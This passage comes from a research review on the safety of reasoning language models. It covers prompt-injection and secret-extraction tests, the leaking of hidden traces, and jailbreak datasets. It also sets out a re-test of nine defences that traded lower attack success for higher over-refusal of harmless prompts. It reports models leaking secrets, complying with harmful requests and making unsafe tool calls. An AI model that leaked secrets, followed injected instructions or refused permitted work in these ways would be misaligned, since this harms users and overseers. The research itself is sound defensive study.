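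The researchers used budget forcing, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a reasoning trace reached its budget, they ended it and prompted the model for a final answer. If the model stopped earlier, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

In the prompt-injection test, each of 500 documents contained an unrelated question that the model was supposed to ignore. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of these questions with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. In a second test, a malicious user tried to obtain a secret contained in the system prompt. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time with the smallest budget and about 80% with the largest.

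Thinking time made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. On 450 requests in 45 categories, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every thinking budget, and the other models' rates also changed only slightly.

Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra thinking to help. The tests also differed in whether the prompt stated a rule. In the first two tests it did, so a longer trace gave the model more chances to notice and apply the rule. The harmful requests came without a rule, and they were undisguised, so the model had no hidden intent to discover. The flat result is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks. In the earlier comparisons, turning thinking on also had almost no effect on results for undisguised requests, but it did affect results for disguised ones.

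Budget forcing controls the length of a reasoning trace but not its content. The model may spend the extra tokens working on the task, so a longer trace may not contain more of the safety reasoning that Wei and colleagues linked to refusals.

### Harmful content in the reasoning trace

The results so far cover only the final answer. Wu and colleagues also checked the traces and found that the effect of longer thinking reversed there. In the prompt-injection test, one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept its trace free of the attacker's content about 90% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens, but less than 20% with 16,000. Its score for keeping secrets out of the trace fell by roughly 60%. For harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%.

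The researchers explain the direction of this effect with a simple bound. Suppose that each new token has at least a probability *p* of being malicious, whatever the model has written before. The chance that one token is safe is then at most 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *L* tokens are safe is at most (1 − *p*)ᴸ. The probability of at least one malicious token is therefore at least

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ.

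If *p* is 0.0001, this gives about 1% for a trace of 100 tokens and 80% for one of 16,000.

A minimum risk for every token is a strong assumption. The risk differs between prompts and depends on what the model has already written, and it may fall almost to zero once the model has decided to refuse. If 5% of traces contained harmful content within their first 100 tokens and the risk then stayed constant, only 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 0.03%, would still be safe after 16,000 tokens. The 20% to 40% declines for harmful requests are far smaller than this calculation implies. The bound remains valid if *p* is tiny, but it is then too weak to predict much.

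The chance that a reasoning trace contains something harmful can't fall as the trace grows, because adding text doesn't remove what is already there. This part of the argument needs no assumption about *p*. It applies better to leaking a password than to leaking dangerous instructions, which usually take a whole passage.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that how much a bad trace matters depends on the threat. A prompt-injection attacker usually wants to control the final answer or action. If the model discusses the planted question in its trace and then sets it aside, there may be no damage, so the fall from 90% to below 20% is less alarming than it looks. But when the trace is visible, any secret in it has leaked, and any harmful instructions in it are usable even if the final answer is a refusal.

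Developers can reduce these risks by hiding the trace, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly do, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its trace. Wu and colleagues give two reasons why hiding the trace may not be enough.

First, some models use tools while they reason, so an attack can cause a harmful action before the final answer. The researchers simulated this by telling open-weight models that they could call tools while reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens and about 87% with 8,000. These models had no built-in ability to use tools during reasoning, so the result is only a first indication of how models with that ability would behave.

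Second, attackers can sometimes make a model reveal its hidden trace. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to do this at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The competition did not test whether longer traces leak more often.

### When training has prepared the model

OpenAI's study also included images altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. More thinking helped much less with these images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which set out to explain why, reports that the attack's success rate on one set fell only from 46% to 39%.

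The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis predicts that extra computation while answering improves robustness more when the model's training data more closely resembles the parts of the attacked input. A model can apply a safety rule only if it still understands the input well enough to follow instructions about it. In one example, a model described an altered picture of a waterbird as a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which saw only that description, could not identify the bird even with a large reasoning budget.

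McDonald and colleagues compared three related vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training, which exposes a model to altered inputs so that it learns to handle them. Each arrow in the table shows the change when the researchers added a defensive instruction, repeated a defensive text five times, or asked for written reasoning.

| Measure (higher is safer) | Low initial robustness (LLaVA) | Medium (FARE) | High (Delta2) |
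|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on attacked images, no added defence | 1.0 | 20.1 | 61.5 |
| Attacker's loss, without → with defensive instruction | 2.0 → attack succeeded | 7.0 → 7.2 | 12.4 → 21.1 |
| Steps to a successful attack, large image changes | 6.2 → 7.4 | 6.7 → 9.2 | 25.4 → 63.2 |
| Steps to a successful attack, small image changes | 5.7 → 7.0 | 18.8 → 27.2 | Attack failed |
| Accuracy on altered images, without → with written reasoning | 38.0% → 44.5% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

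The attacker's loss measures how unlikely the model is to produce the sentence the attacker wants. The defensive instruction clearly helped only the most robust model. Repeating the defensive text also helped that model most, and the medium model gained more when the changes to the image were small. Both results fit the hypothesis. However, the extra computation in both experiments came from a longer prompt, not a longer reasoning trace.

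The test of written reasoning is closer to the other studies in this section, but its evidence is weaker. Accuracy rose by 6.5, 9.5 and 11 percentage points, and McDonald and colleagues counted only the last two gains as statistically significant. The test used 200 images, so the gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points differ by only six images. In two much larger models without adversarial training, written reasoning raised accuracy on the altered images by only 0.5 and 5 points.

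The researchers also tested InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, with budgets of up to thousands of tokens. Longer reasoning significantly improved its accuracy on altered images only after adversarial training of the part that processes images. After some forms of that training, extra reasoning added little, apparently because the training had already provided most of the improvement. More initial robustness does not always mean a larger gain from longer reasoning.

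All this evidence comes from attacks on images, mostly in tasks such as naming an object, and none of it concerns harmful requests. If the hypothesis also holds for text, longer thinking should help most against disguises that the model learned to understand in training. This fits an earlier result, in which ARMOR's library of disguises protected the model trained to use it but hardly changed o1's ASR.

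### Reasoning-effort settings on newer models

Many newer models let users choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, which makes these experiments easier to run. Two 2026 studies found almost the reverse of the 2025 pattern. More reasoning helped a lot against one kind of harmful request and slightly against prompt injection.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests that no single part of the prompt states in full. The model must combine several fragments, sometimes scattered through a long document, to work out what the user wants. They varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

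In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026; not the DoubtProbe team) tested prompt injection on GPT-5.6-Terra, a commercial OpenAI model working as an agent on shopping, coding and everyday tasks. Their attacker was a language model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) against a series of increasingly robust targets.

| Attack success rate | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
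|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in fragments, short prompt (gpt-oss-120b) | 28% | 9% | 8% |
| Harmful request in fragments, 64,000-token prompt (gpt-oss-120b) | 88% | 60% | 37% |
| Prompt injection, one attempt (GPT-5.6-Terra) | 19.4% | 18.3% | 17.6% |
| Prompt injection, ten attempts (GPT-5.6-Terra) | 48.4% | 45.0% | 43.6% |

More reasoning effort made the model considerably better at refusing harmful requests. Wu and colleagues found that thinking time made no difference, but their requests stated the harmful aim openly, whereas here the model had to work it out before it could refuse. Even at high effort, more than a third of the attacks in long prompts succeeded. In short prompts, nearly all of the benefit came from moving from low to medium effort.

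Fu and colleagues examined the reasoning traces of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, it failed to recognise the combined request as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort, 21.7% at medium and 13.0% at high. It noted the danger but complied anyway in 20.3% of cases at low effort and 10.0% at high, a less sharp fall. Extra thinking seems to help models notice harm more than it helps them act on what they notice. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes a similar problem in tests of harmful requests. Reasoning models usually recognised that a subject was controversial but often gave detailed answers anyway. Turning thinking on had mixed effects on safety in those tests, although it clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4.

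Fu and colleagues scored responses leniently, counting one as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest of five harm scores. Their effort experiment also used only harmful requests, so it can't show whether more effort led to more refusals of harmless ones.

That matters because two trained defences achieved part of their safety in this way. Fu and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled model the same kind of fragmented request. The model avoided full compliance 34.2% of the time without either defence, 55.0% after STAR-1 training and 82.3% after SafePath training. But over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with STAR-1 and 41.2% with SafePath.

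Raising GPT-5.6-Terra's reasoning effort had a small effect on prompt injection that was not consistent across tasks. On coding tasks, single attack attempts succeeded slightly more often at high effort (31.4%) than at low effort (30.6%). On the Slack tasks of a second benchmark, the success rate fell from 63.1% at low effort to 51.4% at high effort. Yin and colleagues did not retrain the attacker for each setting, so an attacker trained against high effort might have succeeded more often at that setting. In OpenAI's 2025 browsing test, attack success often fell to zero. The results probably differ because Yin and colleagues used a stronger attacker, as well as a different model and tasks.

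Other safeguards can matter far more than thinking. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, including prompt injection tests on the model as a browser agent. With thinking on, the attack success rate was 31.5% without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. With the safeguards on and thinking off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

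## An independent re-test of nine defences

Most of the results for trained defences so far come from the teams that built them. Ri and colleagues applied nine defences, none of them their own, to the same four models and scored them all the same way. None of the nine lowered both the attack success rate (ASR) and the over-refusal rate (ORR) on any model.

### Models, prompts and defences

The four models, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, are open-weight reasoning models with 7 to about 20 billion parameters. Of the 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 were disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 500 came from Fortress, a set of expert-written prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime. The 2,885 harmless prompts came from three tests of over-refusal: OR-Bench-Hard (1,319), FalseReject (1,187) and CoCoNot (379).

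Each model could think for up to 16,384 tokens. Four classifiers evaluated each final answer, and the main results use the share of their votes. If three of the four label an answer as complying with a harmful prompt, it counts as three-quarters of a successful attack.

Three of the defences insert text into the reasoning trace and leave the model's parameters alone:

- SafePath, in the version tested here, opens the trace with "Let's think about safety first."
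- PSR (progressive self-reflection) is the method, described earlier, that checks the text every 32 tokens.
- SafeRemind tracks how uncertain the model is about its next token. A sudden drop suggests that the model is settling on a course, and SafeRemind then inserts a question about possible harm, up to three times per prompt.

The other six change the parameters through training:

- STAR-1 fine-tunes the model on 1,000 traces that apply safety policies.
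- SafeKey builds on STAR-1 and adds two training objectives that concentrate on the "key sentence", where a trace turns towards a safe answer.
- R1-ACT uses 959 harmful requests with traces that assess the harm at the start and then refuse.
- ThinkSafe fine-tunes the model on safety traces that it wrote itself.
- STAIR fine-tunes on 20,000 examples, then searches over possible reasoning steps and trains the model to prefer the better ones, in three rounds.
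- RAPO rewards safety analysis whose depth suits the request.

### Lower attack success, more over-refusal

The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B ASR | Qwen3-8B ORR | Phi-4 ASR | Phi-4 ORR | GPT-OSS ASR | GPT-OSS ORR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 47.3% | 38.5% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| PSR | 86.9% | 6.1% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% | 11.0% | 33.3% | 70.4% | 21.3% | 49.2% |
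| SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% | 31.9% | 71.9% | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 35.8% | 45.3% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 52.7% | 33.5% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 53.5% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 55.4% | 53.4% | 44.0% | 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 47.5% | 38.8% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

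Olmo started with an ASR of 70.6% and an ORR of 21.2%. The three defences that insert text cut its ASR to 31–38% but raised its ORR to 44–49%. Across all four models, every defence that lowered the ASR also raised the ORR. Some defences raised both, and R1-ACT did so on every model except Qwen.

Training could also make an already cautious model easier to jailbreak. STAR-1 raised the ASR of GPT-OSS from 26.5% to 71.7% and lowered its ORR from 44.9% to 14.8%, and SafeKey had almost the same effect. Traces written by another model may have overwritten some of GPT-OSS's existing safety training. ThinkSafe, which uses the model's own traces, lowered GPT-OSS's ASR to 18.8%. However, the methods differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the traces' source.

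### A worked example of the trade-off

One way to combine the two rates is to calculate

1 − ASR − ORR.

This equals Zhang and colleagues' harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones.

ThinkSafe raised the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.07 (1 − 0.869 − 0.060) without a defence to 0.25 (1 − 0.309 − 0.446). STAR-1 lowered the gap for GPT-OSS from 0.29 (1 − 0.265 − 0.449) without a defence to 0.14 (1 − 0.717 − 0.148). By this measure, ThinkSafe helped Qwen and STAR-1 harmed GPT-OSS.

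But the gap can widen without the model getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose a model gives each prompt a suspicion score and refuses those that score above a threshold. The gap is zero if the threshold is so lax that the model refuses nothing or so strict that it refuses everything, and larger in between. The original Qwen model is close to the lax extreme, since it refused only 13.1% of the harmful prompts and 6.0% of the harmless ones. A stricter threshold would therefore widen its gap even if every score stayed the same.

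By a rough calculation, more than half of ThinkSafe's gain could come from a stricter refusal threshold alone. The calculation assumes that the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. Qwen's original refusal rates then put the centres of the curves 0.43 standard deviations apart. If only the threshold moved, until the model refused 44.6% of harmless prompts, it would refuse about 62% of harmful ones, a gap of 0.17. The rest of the gain may come from the model getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but that depends on the assumed curves. If the curve for harmful prompts were about an eighth narrower than the other, the threshold would explain the whole gain.

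The same calculation makes STAR-1's effect on GPT-OSS look worse. A laxer threshold alone would have reduced the gap from 0.29 to about 0.24, but the gap actually fell to 0.14.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly redistribute refusals between harmful and harmless prompts. RAPO fits that description less well than the others. On Olmo, it cut the ASR to 17.7% with an ORR of 49.9%, while SafePath had almost the same ORR but an ASR of 30.7%. RAPO raised Olmo's gap from 0.08 to 0.32, whereas a stricter threshold alone would have raised it only to about 0.10. On Qwen, RAPO had a lower ASR and a lower ORR than STAR-1, R1-ACT and STAIR.

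Part of RAPO's advantage may come from the choice of test prompts. WildJailbreak supplied four-fifths of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones, so a model could widen its gap by learning to refuse prompts in WildJailbreak's style. RAPO's training data included 300 prompts from WildJailbreak's training set.

RAPO also did badly on Phi-4 and GPT-OSS, where its gap was below zero. Its code assumes Qwen3's trace format, so Ri and colleagues had to adapt it for these two models. They say the changes preserve the method, but the adaptation could still have caused the poor results.

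### What the prompts can show

Ri and colleagues deliberately chose hard prompts, so an ORR of 45% on this collection does not mean that a model refuses almost half of ordinary users' requests. Without a defence, GPT-OSS refused 58.1% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts but only 7.9% of the safe questions in XSTest.

With any of the three inserted-text defences, Phi-4 refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones (71.9% against 68.1% with SafePath). The harmless prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, while the harmful ones use disguises meant to prevent them. The defences made Phi-4 more cautious about both kinds of prompt, but no better at looking past these surface features to tell them apart.

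Most of the harmful prompts are written like jailbreaks, but the study doesn't directly examine jailbreak attacks. It reports one ASR per defence across all harmful prompts, so it can't show, for example, whether a defence works against role-play but fails against ciphers. No attacker adapted prompts to a defence, and every conversation had a single turn. The models were of moderate size. Larger models might make better use of their reasoning, though Ri and colleagues point to earlier evidence that size alone does not make refusals robust.

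### Does the thinking decide the outcome?

The defences rest on the assumption that a model uses its reasoning trace to decide whether to refuse. Ri and colleagues tested this on the original models in several ways.

They first trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using only the model's internal representation at the first token of the trace. On examples not used in training, the probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance, so guessing would give 0.5. Its balanced accuracy on unseen examples, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was about 88%.

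At the first token, traces that would end in refusal differed clearly from those that would end in compliance. The difference faded in the middle of the trace and became clear again at the end. Five more models showed the same pattern, including the larger Qwen3-32B and two that had been trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

The researchers then cut traces off partway and had the model finish each one many times from the same point. If the outcome were still open at that point, some continuations should end in refusal and others in compliance. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the trace.

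Many traces nevertheless read like deliberation. Ri and colleagues had three commercial models label each sentence as leaning towards compliance, leaning towards refusal or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, changed stance at least once. For each change, they sampled 100 continuations to test whether it had shifted the final answers. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect, and about three-quarters of all changes came when the outcome was already fixed.

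This test can miss modest effects. If refusals and compliances were about equally likely and each side of the comparison had 100 continuations, a shift would need to be about 14 percentage points to be significant. The stance labels are also imperfect, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64.4% of the passages. But when a passage did have a significant effect, it pushed the answer in the direction of its stated stance 87% to 98% of the time, so real deliberation seems to occur in these models, though not often.

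Changing the length of the trace did not clearly help either. The researchers cut traces to a fraction of their natural length, or blocked the token that ends the trace so the model had to continue. For most models, more thinking increased compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts, and thinking beyond the natural end changed little. GPT-OSS complied less when it thought more, and its lower ASR tended to come with a higher ORR. Some of the gain that Fu and colleagues saw in gpt-oss models at higher reasoning effort may therefore have come from general caution.

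The defences did not make the traces more deliberative. The three defences that insert text each cut the number of changes of stance in Olmo's traces by more than 60%, including the changes that had affected the answer. Training on the model's own traces (ThinkSafe and STAIR) reduced changes of stance further and left the outcome as predictable from the first token as before. STAR-1 and SafeKey made the outcome less predictable, lowering the probe's AUROC by 0.11, but left the number of changes that affected the answer about the same.

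### Why early prediction does not make the reasoning idle

The representation at the first token already reflects the whole prompt. If a model's reasoning reliably leads from certain kinds of prompt to a refusal, a probe can learn to recognise those prompts and predict the refusal, even if the model needs the reasoning to reach it. Agreement between the repeated continuations doesn't show that the reasoning is unnecessary either, because sound reasoning should reach the same verdict every time.

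To show that a trace has no effect on the answer, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer stays the same. The test of stance changes comes closest, and its results suggest that most back-and-forth in a trace has little effect. But SafePath's five added words lowered Olmo's ASR by 40 percentage points, so a decision that is predictable at the first token can still change. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* similarly finds that a short reminder, inserted when the reasoning turns harmful, is needed only in the first few steps. In both cases, however, the added text came from outside the model, so neither result shows that the model's own reasoning would have changed the outcome.

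Safety reasoning also matters during training, even if the finished model makes little use of it. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) removed the reasoning traces from their training data but kept the refusals. The average share of safe answers fell from 93.3% to 79.2% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and from 94.6% to 89.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) removed the traces only from the refusals. The combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals rose from 29.5% to 44.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, although the smallest Qwen3 model did slightly better without the traces.

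These ablations are compatible with Ri and colleagues' results. Training on traces could teach a model to recognise which prompts to refuse as soon as it reads them. Zhu and colleagues' models kept most of their resistance when they could not write a trace, which fits this explanation.

### How the results compare with the original claims

The largest disagreement concerns ThinkSafe. For Qwen3-8B, Lee and colleagues report that it cut harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 38.4% to 7.4%, while refusals on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. The re-test also found a large fall in ASR, but it found a 38.6-point rise in ORR.

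Differences in measurement explain much of this. XSTest is too easy to reveal over-refusal in this model, which in the re-test refused only 1.1% of XSTest's questions but 7.9% of FalseReject's. To measure attack success, Lee and colleagues counted answers that a classifier judged harmful, whereas the re-test counted any compliance. A harmless answer that complies with a disguised request therefore counts as a success only in the re-test. This probably contributes to the gap between the two baselines for the undefended model on WildJailbreak, 38.4% in one study and 85.7% in the other.

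The training also differed. Lee and colleagues made three passes over their data and adjusted a small part of the network. Ri and colleagues made one pass, adjusted more kinds of layer in Qwen and used a different classifier to filter the data. The ORR that Ri and colleagues measured is strong evidence that their version of ThinkSafe over-refuses on hard prompts, but weaker evidence that Lee and colleagues' model does.

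The original STAR-1 paper had already described the problem. Wang, Tu and colleagues found that two of their models answered only 68.9% of XSTest's safe questions on average. Adding 915 harmless examples to the training data raised this to 78.1% but lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. The re-test used the original 1,000 examples, so it did not evaluate the expanded mixture.

The re-test also used larger training batches. With the original batch size, five passes over 1,000 examples make about 39 updates to the model, compared with roughly 8 to 20 in the re-test. Weaker training might explain a small safety gain, but it would not explain why GPT-OSS became so much more compliant, because an undertrained model should behave much as it did before training.

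*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) proposed two versions of a defence, and the re-test covered the one that needs no training. In the original experiments, this version lowered an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average harmfulness score on two benchmarks from 36.8% to 15.3%. The re-test confirmed that it reduces compliance, but also found that it increases over-refusal, which the original paper's main results do not measure.

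The trained version did better against jailbreaks. Jeung and colleagues report that, for the same DeepSeek model, the ASR fell from 82.7% to 5.7% for role-play prompts, from 95.0% to 26.3% for PAIR and from 16.4% to 1.2% for requests in other languages. Ri and colleagues did not test the trained version.

Lee and colleagues re-tested STAR-1 and other defences as comparisons for their own method. The table gives the share of harmful answers to StrongREJECT's undisguised requests, before and after training.

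| Defence | DeepSeek-distilled model | Original authors | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | Qwen, 7B | 63.9% → 1.0% | 63.6% → 47.9% |
| STAR-1 | Llama, 8B | 40.9% → 0.0% | 54.0% → 3.5% |
| SafePath, trained | Qwen, 7B | 49.2% → 10.4% | 63.6% → 64.9% |
| SafePath, trained | Llama, 8B | 37.3% → 0.0% | 54.0% → 51.4% |

In the first row, the two teams started from almost the same rate and ended 47 points apart. SafePath hardly worked when Lee and colleagues re-tested it. They say they kept each defence's original settings, but they trained every model with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. STAR-1's own team trained all the parameters. SafePath's training lasts only 20 to 100 steps, which may be too few for LoRA to change a model much.

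Fu and colleagues got different results again on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled model, where STAR-1 and SafePath both reduced compliance but raised over-refusal on XSTest above 35%. Lee and colleagues measured over-refusal of only 2.4% for STAR-1 and 0% for SafePath at that size. The name of a defence is evidently a poor guide to how a model will behave unless the training details are the same.

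RAPO's team reported an ASR of 5.6% on WildJailbreak for a DeepSeek-distilled model that the re-test did not use. In the re-test, RAPO's lowest ASR on the combined harmful prompts was 17.7%.

The nine defences do not include several whose training directly targets over-refusal. RECAP, for example, lowered the ASR in its authors' tests without raising over-refusal on XSTest. TARS, the method in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), uses RL on harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts, with a reward that discourages overcautious refusals. Ri and colleagues cite TARS but did not test it, so it is still unclear whether such rewards can reduce both the ASR and over-refusal on their harder prompts.

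## Benchmark tests of ordinary ability after safety training

Safety training can reduce a model's ability on ordinary tasks, a loss called the safety tax. Estimates of this loss range from zero to more than 30 percentage points, sometimes for the same training data. Researchers trained different models in different ways, and small losses are hard to measure.

### How to measure the tax

Sun and colleagues, who developed SAVeR², give a formal definition. Let *J*(θ) be a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks when its parameters are θ. If θ₀ are the parameters before safety training and θ those after it, the tax is

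max(0, *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ)).

If a model's benchmark score falls from 60% to 57% after safety training, the safety tax is three points. If the score rises, the tax is counted as zero. Even when training leaves a model's true ability unchanged, chance alone will produce a positive tax about half the time. Averaging these taxes over many models would therefore suggest a loss where there is none, so it is better to average all the score changes, positive and negative, so that gains offset losses.

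The right baseline is the same model just before safety training. One 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on STAR-1 averaged 43.0% on five benchmarks, 1.2 points below the DeepSeek-distilled model it started from but 26.9 points above an ordinary chat model of the same size. The 26.9-point gap mostly reflects training in reasoning.

Even a comparison with the right baseline can miss a loss of ability if the safety training includes practice on ordinary problems. The practice may offset the damage from the safety examples, leaving a measured loss of zero. Measuring the effect of the safety examples alone requires a comparison with a model that had only the practice. Sun and colleagues use this comparison to derive their gradient correction.

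The benchmark must also be hard enough to reveal a loss of ability. Qwen3-8B solves 94% of MATH-500 before any safety training, so a similar model could get worse at harder mathematics without losing many points on MATH-500.

Sampling noise is larger on benchmarks with fewer questions. A score *p* on *n* questions has a standard error of roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so a score of 50% has a standard error of nine points. For MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with about 12,000 questions, the standard error is less than half a point. Papers usually give each benchmark equal weight in their averages, so one AIME problem counts as much as 400 MMLU-Pro questions.

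### Direct refusals and long traces

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how safety training affects the ordinary ability of reasoning models. They studied a simplified version of developers' usual process, which is to train a chat model to reason and then train it on safety data. They started with finished reasoning models and did the safety training themselves, with five passes over 1,000 harmful requests.

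They compared their own safety dataset, DirectRefusal, with a sample from an existing one, SafeChain. DirectRefusal gives every request the same short reasoning trace followed by a refusal. SafeChain has long reasoning traces, and its developers had reported that it could even improve reasoning on some benchmarks. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the last column is the share of 1,000 harmful requests that received harmful answers.

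| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model less accurate than the original chat model. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. Nearly half of that smaller drop comes from three AIME problems, although scores on GPQA and MATH-500 also fell.

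Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable in this pipeline, but their results for two other models complicate that conclusion. LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA after SafeChain training, yet its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek-distilled model of the same size answered only two fewer questions correctly out of 198, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%.

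The harmful requests were undisguised, so these safety scores do not measure resistance to jailbreaks. Some requests were also barely harmful, such as one for a Spanish swear word. After SafeChain training, the model still answered that request but got the word wrong, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be a sign of its weaker reasoning.

### The much smaller loss with STAR-1

Wang and colleagues found that safety training on their STAR-1 dataset caused almost no loss of ordinary ability. To build the dataset, they collected about 41,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and sorted them into eight categories, each with a written policy. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each request using the relevant policy. GPT-4o then graded the results for safety, use of the right rules, and sound reasoning. The team took the 2,368 examples that got full marks on all three and cut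 them to 1,000, keeping a balance of categories and sources.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five DeepSeek-distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average share of safe answers on four benchmarks rose from 54.0% to 94.0%. On WildJailbreak, the only one of the four built to test disguised requests, it rose by 35.4 percentage points. Average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks fell by 1.1 points. The 7-billion-parameter model had the largest drop, 3.0 points, while the largest model improved by 1.3 points.

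The average loss of 1.1 points is hard to distinguish from noise and comes mainly from the smaller tests. Scores on MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 hardly changed on average. Together, the five models solved 5 fewer of 150 AIME problems and 13 fewer of 820 tasks on HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises. Four of the five models did worse on HumanEval, so a small loss in programming ability is possible, but the largest model solved 12 more tasks than before.

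Several differences between the experiments could explain why Huang and colleagues found so much larger a tax.

Both teams trained on the same amount of data, making five passes over 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues also compared 1,000 SafeChain examples with the full 40,000. Training on the larger set lowered average reasoning accuracy by a further 1.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter one.

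Trace length is a better explanation for DirectRefusal's results. Its examples all teach the model to stop thinking after a stock phrase, and a model may carry that habit over to mathematics. An experiment by Lee and colleagues is consistent with this. When they removed the traces from ThinkSafe's refusals, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 64.1% on reasoning after training, compared with 67.6% when the traces were included.

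**The source of the traces** may matter too. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces in STAR-1, and the five models Wang and colleagues trained had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. SafeChain's traces also come from a DeepSeek-R1 model. In Huang and colleagues' tests, training on them lowered the DeepSeek-distilled model's GPQA score by one point and the other two models' scores by seven and eight points. All three models were built from the same chat model and had identical safety training, so the comparison is fairly clean. However, the DeepSeek-distilled model also gained less safety than s1.1, so the training may have changed it less.

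Huang and colleagues' experiments used a learning rate five times higher. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, so this difference could explain much of the gap even if the data were the same.

### Rewriting traces in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, argue that the source of the traces is the main cause of the loss in ability. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training examples. If the model already gives those tokens high probability, its parameters change little. A trace written by another model contains many tokens that the model being trained would be unlikely to produce, and learning to produce them shifts it away from its own way of reasoning.

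In their remedy, Distribution-Grounded Refinement, the model rewrites each trace and each answer in its own words before training. A filter discards any rewrite that exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, and restores the original text. The fine-tuning stays the same.

The researchers tested how safety training affects ordinary ability on s1.1-7B with three datasets. The model's reasoning score, an average over GPQA, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K (school-level word problems), was 57.8% before safety training.

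| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | WildJailbreak safe, original text | WildJailbreak safe, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 95.6% | 97.2% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 100% | 100% |

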